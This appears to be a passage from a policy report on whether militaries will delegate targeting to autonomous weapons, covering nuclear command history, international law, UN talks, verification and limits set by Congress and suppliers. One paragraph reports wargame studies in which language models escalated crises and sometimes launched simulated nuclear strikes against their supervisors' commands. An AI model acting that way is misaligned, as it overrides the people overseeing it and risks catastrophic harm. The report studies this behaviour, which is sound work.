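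This result supports the claim that people who fear losing command will consider giving authority away, and suggests that the fear may lead to delegation more readily than to a first strike. It may not transfer to a commander deciding what drones can do, because the consequences of using nuclear weapons are so extreme. Delegation could be more likely with conventional weapons, because mistakes do less damage, or less likely, because losing a few ships threatens a country far less than losing its nuclear forces.

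### Wargames with language models

Some researchers have replaced human players with language models. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five models acted as military or foreign policy decision-makers and could choose actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five showed statistically significant initial escalation, sometimes suddenly. Violent and nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models took some. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, better reasoning did not remove the risk, and models sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' commands.

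Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put newer models in simulated nuclear crises. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons. But *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found much less escalation at first. League and Dawson placed two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis and let the models set their own goals. The states avoided war, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models started using nuclear weapons only when that state had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

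League and Dawson suggest that the objective may cause the escalation, whereas others attribute it to the models or the texts they were trained on. League and Dawson ran each version too few times to settle this. Their games also differed from Payne's in that their models could propose any move, while his chose from a list. They recommend a few hundred runs with one model to test the effects of the objective and the range of moves separately.

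In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions and strategies, so a language model is a doubtful substitute for a panel of experts.

These studies can help judge whether commanders should consult language models in a crisis, but none can show whether an autonomous weapon would start a war by accident. The models read a description of a crisis and choose a policy, as a president or adviser might. The software on a drone that hunts for launchers only classifies objects in camera images, so it fails in different ways. A president would usually have time to reject a model's advice, but people may not have time to stop the drone.

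### How nuclear powers handled the loss of command

Both superpowers faced a similar problem during the Cold War, because a surprise attack might kill the leaders who would order a response. President Eisenhower delegated authority in stages, first for defence and then for retaliation. In 1956 he authorised the military to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft. In 1957 he approved advance authority for certain senior commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack if they had no time or means to reach the president. By the end of 1959 the commanders had detailed instructions.

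Eisenhower worried that someone lower down the chain of command might do something foolish. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a substantial Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy left commanders with this authority, but in 1962 he ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that troops could not arm them without a code from higher command.

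The Soviet Union relied more on machinery. Accounts of its Perimeter system, which dates from the 1980s, disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. According to Horowitz, most describe a system that would try to contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order to fire. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who worked on the system, told *Wired* in 2009 that it was meant to discourage hasty launches, because Soviet leaders who received an uncertain warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died.

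This history shows that fear of losing command can lead a cautious government to delegate in peacetime. But Eisenhower delegated to a few senior officers, and in most accounts Perimeter would also have passed authority to people rather than machines. Advance authority also suited nuclear retaliation better than it suits conventional war. The targets were mostly fixed, and once the bombs had exploded, a nuclear attack on the country would have been hard to mistake for a technical fault. In a conventional war in the western Pacific, commanders would have to respond to jamming, damaged satellites and conflicting reports of who had fired.

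### Keeping command without giving it away

A military can also reduce the pressure to delegate by making its forces and command links harder to destroy. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling argued that the United States needed forces that could survive an attack and respond "with care, control, and sensitivity". The country began sending missile submarines on patrol that year. From February 1961 until 1990 the Air Force kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock, so that an attack on headquarters would not leave the bombers and missiles without orders.

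Horowitz similarly expects nuclear-armed states to take fewer dangerous risks with AI when they are confident that they could retaliate after a first strike. He also argues that leaders avoid limiting their own choices because they value control over escalation, and that militaries want weapons that work. These motives explain why the United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. Horowitz acknowledges that Russia is a large exception. It has described plans for Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo that might wait near an enemy's coast for years.

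However, the United States continued for a time to delegate nuclear authority in advance even after it had forces that could survive a first strike. President Johnson renewed the delegation in 1964, when the submarines and the command aircraft were already in service. American leaders still could not be sure that someone with authority to order the use of nuclear weapons would survive.

Conventional forces are harder to protect in this way because one protective measure can undermine another. Spreading aircraft over ten airfields, for example, makes them harder to destroy but gives headquarters ten sites to keep in contact with. Hardened shelters, spare satellites and buried cables help, but they take years to build. A government that starts preparing in the middle of a crisis can change the rules of engagement much more quickly.

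Losing contact with headquarters doesn't by itself require machines to choose targets. If an American unit on a Japanese island can no longer reach Hawaii, its officer in charge may still have a working link to the drones the unit has launched. A government could authorise that officer in advance to approve attacks, much as Eisenhower authorised his commanders. The machines would need that authority only if the unit also lost contact with its drones, or had more in the air than it could control.

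Taiwan's own forces may feel the pressure most. They have no distant bases to fall back on, and China could attack their headquarters and cut the island's undersea cables to the rest of the world. Taipei therefore has more reason than Washington to decide before a war what its units may do without orders. It could still give that authority to officers rather than to machines, as long as enough officers could reach their weapons.

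## Whether law and agreements can slow delegation

A government that plans to give emergency authority to officers rather than machines can still change its mind in a crisis. A treaty, a statute or a supplier's contract might make that change slower or harder. The law of war applies to both choices, but states disagree about whether it requires a person to approve each attack.

### What the law requires of people who plan attacks

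The main duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that China and Russia have joined. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic rules as binding.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm a commander expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage she expects. The rule on precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that limit the danger to civilians. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

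None of these rules mentions approval of each target. Supporters of bounded delegation argue that a commander obeys the rules if she picks a valley with little civilian traffic, sets a time limit and knows how often the software makes mistakes there. Opponents reply that she hasn't judged any particular target. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the user of an autonomous weapon probably won't know what it will strike, or when and where.

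Much of this dispute depends on what counts as one attack. If sending 40 drones into the valley is a single attack, the commander can weigh the expected harm once, before launch, but if each drone's strike is a separate attack, someone arguably has to weigh each one. The Protocol doesn't settle the question, although it forbids bombarding clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were a single target.

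The duty to call off an attack is also hard to apply to a drone that nobody can recall. The drone may search for an hour, whereas an artillery shell, which nobody can recall either, lands within a minute or two near the spot its crew chose.

Jamming complicates the duty to check targets, because the law requires only feasible checks. A commander whose link has failed can't look through the drone's camera. But she usually knows before launch that the link may fail, and she has a choice of weapons. If a fibre-optic drone could reach a launcher and let a pilot look at it before striking, sending an autonomous drone among civilian vehicles would be hard to justify. If only the autonomous drone could reach the launcher, the law is less clear.

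Russia and the United States say existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026. Other governments see a gap in accountability, because the law places duties on states and people, not machines. In 2025 American diplomats objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", saying that the law of war contains no such requirement and that states interpret the words differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The phrase is vague, but the Pentagon's own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise.

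### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have negotiated over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's expert group adopted non-binding "elements of an instrument". They include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures on risk and accountability. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, described them at a meeting the following week, recorded in an unofficial, machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

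A December 2025 draft of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) counts a weapon as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's parameters. This definition may be fairly broad, since it would cover drones sent into a valley with a description of a launcher.

States agreed less on what control requires. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama complained that the report lacked practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct human control. A government that reads the text this way could accept it without changing anything about its weapons.

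Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* ("Countries face the challenge of regulating 'killer robots'") reports that 163 states voted on 29 October for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote took place in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, to which every member state belongs. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained, AFP reported in The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, which commits it to very little.

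The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a rulebook, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States had suggested writing a non-binding text over five years, while the ICRC wanted a treaty within one year. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

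The delegates gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. The conference's president told reporters that some delegates had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, the Turkish outlet Anews reports. The mandate does not specify which weapons the instrument would prohibit. Even if the group recommends a binding protocol, states would still have to adopt and ratify it, so it is unlikely to restrain a major power before 2029.

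Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, so that no single state could veto it. Campaigners have suggested the General Assembly as a forum, and governments banned anti-personnel mines through a separate process in 1997. But China, Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban, and they could stay out of this treaty too.

### Why inspectors can't count autonomous weapons

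Nuclear arms control worked partly because missiles are large and take years to build. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to check declared missiles and count warheads. Large-scale cheating would have required factories, silos or submarines that the other side had a good chance of noticing.

Inspectors could count drones, but they couldn't tell from the count how many need a person's approval to attack. For that they would need access to the software, which few militaries would allow because inspectors could learn from it how to deceive or jam the drones. Even drones that passed inspection could be changed soon afterward. At 15 minutes per drone, 100 technicians could change the software on 10,000 drones in 25 hours.

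Inspectors might learn more from staffing, training and equipment, which are slower to change. An army with 10,000 drones and 500 operators probably doesn't plan to have a person approve each target if it launches them all at once. Training schedules, control stations and the number of relays would give similar clues. This evidence could reveal that a force depends on autonomous targeting, but it couldn't prove that a well-staffed force will always ask for human approval.

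### Rules that are easier to check

Geographic limits are easier to check than limits on software because radar can detect a drone crossing a line. Two rivals could agree to keep armed uncrewed aircraft 50 km from each other's coasts in peacetime. At the narrowest point of the Taiwan Strait, that would leave only a 30 km strip between the two zones. A drone flying at 180 km/h would cross a 50 km zone in about 17 minutes, which is enough time for a telephone call but not for a long investigation. Such a limit could prevent accidents during a crisis, but it would serve no purpose once the two sides were at war.

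A shared channel for reporting incidents would let one government tell another that a drone had malfunctioned, but only if the other government answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The government making the call would also have to know what its own drone did, which is difficult if the drone was out of contact.

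Recorded approvals could help to establish that. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that militaries keep a record of each engagement and give an international body a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short code calculated from the record, and changing the record would change the code. The body would learn nothing about the attack at the time, but if investigators later demanded the record, they could tell whether anyone had altered it. However, the code can't prove that the person who approved the attack thought about it. A military could also run some weapons without recording anything, though it would then have to explain any wreckage that matched no record.

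Bans on particular classes of target would leave militaries free to use autonomy against other targets. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is much less likely than a bus to stop being a lawful target while a drone is searching for it. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it could be full of civilians an hour later.

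These limits would constrain commanders more in some wars than in others. A commander defending Taiwan would mostly want to hit ships, aircraft and launchers, which the ICRC's proposal would permit. In Ukraine, where drones attack individual soldiers, a ban on targeting people would rule out one of the most common uses. Investigators could sometimes detect a violation from the bodies and wreckage, but they would still have to show that no operator had chosen the victims.

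### The American and Chinese promise on nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not provide for inspections.

The promise was easy to make because neither leader wanted to give a machine the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also covers only a small number of decisions, which belong to the most senior people in each country. Conventional attacks may number in the thousands each day, governments already delegate them to junior officers, and a delay of a few seconds can mean losing a ship. A government would gain little by breaking its nuclear promise, but it might lose a battle if it required approval for every drone attack.

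The promise was also narrow. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9 to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States had already promised to keep people in control of decisions on nuclear use, so it probably objected to something broader in the text. The Lima statement still shows that rivals can agree on a principle they can't verify, at least when both would follow it anyway.

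### Limits from Congress

Congress could bind the Pentagon more firmly than Directive 3000.09 does, because the Pentagon can't rewrite a statute. The Senate committee's June draft would turn the directive's standard and reviews into law but would still let a machine choose targets. The stricter AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation.

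Supporters want a law because an administration can loosen a policy quickly and without a public vote. Opponents worry that Congress would write a fixed rule for technology that changes every few months, and that an enemy would plan around any delay the law imposed.

A waiver is the usual compromise, and Americans for Responsible Innovation included one in its five-second proposal. A waiver that takes effect as soon as the Pentagon notifies Congress won't stop a defence secretary on the first day of a war, but it would record who made the decision. Congress could also make each waiver expire after 30 days unless members voted to renew it, so that somebody would have to defend the decision again after the initial shock had passed.

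### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can also restrict how a military uses its software. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, but on 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to remove the two limits.

Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. Pentagon officials answered that they had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, that the law already governed what they could do, and that a company should not decide how the military operates. Their objection has some merit, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But a company can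 reasonably decline to sell a product for a job it believes the product will do badly.

The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying. Central Command was reportedly still using Claude when the war with Iran began a day later.

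Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a different law while it considered the case. The judges gave weight to the military's need to manage its AI suppliers during a war. Both rulings were interim and concerned how a government may treat a supplier, and neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

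Anthropic's rival OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The agreement forbids using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, the agreement may allow much of what Anthropic refused.

One company's refusal can therefore delay the Pentagon only until it finds another supplier. A refusal also affects planning software like Maven more than it affects drones, because the small image-recognition programs that drones use to find a tank or a launcher don't need a model like Claude.

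### Would the rules survive the first days of a war?

The history of submarine warfare gives strong reason to doubt that law and agreements can slow delegation. In the 1930s the major naval powers, including the United States, agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting its crew and passengers in a place of safety. Surfacing to do this exposed the submarine to attack. Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. A rule that people must approve each target would impose a similar handicap, and a government could drop the rule with an order the enemy might never see.

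States can abandon an arms treaty out of fear even before a war starts. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states kept to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines for years, while an attack seemed unlikely. In 2025 they all decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia.

Poison gas is the best example of major powers holding back a weapon in wartime. Britain and Germany both held large stocks in the Second World War and did not use them on the battlefield against each other, mainly because each expected the other to retaliate. Japan did use gas against China, which could not reply in kind. A threat to retaliate would be much less credible if the rule were that a person must approve each strike, because soldiers know when they have been gassed but can't easily tell whether a person approved the drone that hit them.

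The better reason to expect some rules to last is that they limit what militaries build before a war. Militaries would fight the first days mostly with the weapons and crews they already had. If a law had kept a military from developing autonomous attack modes, its engineers would not have tested them against realistic targets, nor would its units have practised with them. A commander could order technicians to install such a mode overnight, but she would risk hitting her own side's ships. That risk might deter her for the first few days, when a mistaken attack could do the most to widen the war.

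This protection is weaker if the army already uses the same software for another purpose. A system that defends a ship automatically, or a drone that recognises tanks so it can stay locked on to one, may need little new work to attack by itself. A ban on autonomous attacks on people is more likely to last in a war over Taiwan, because commanders would want to hit ships and launchers first and would give up little by obeying it.
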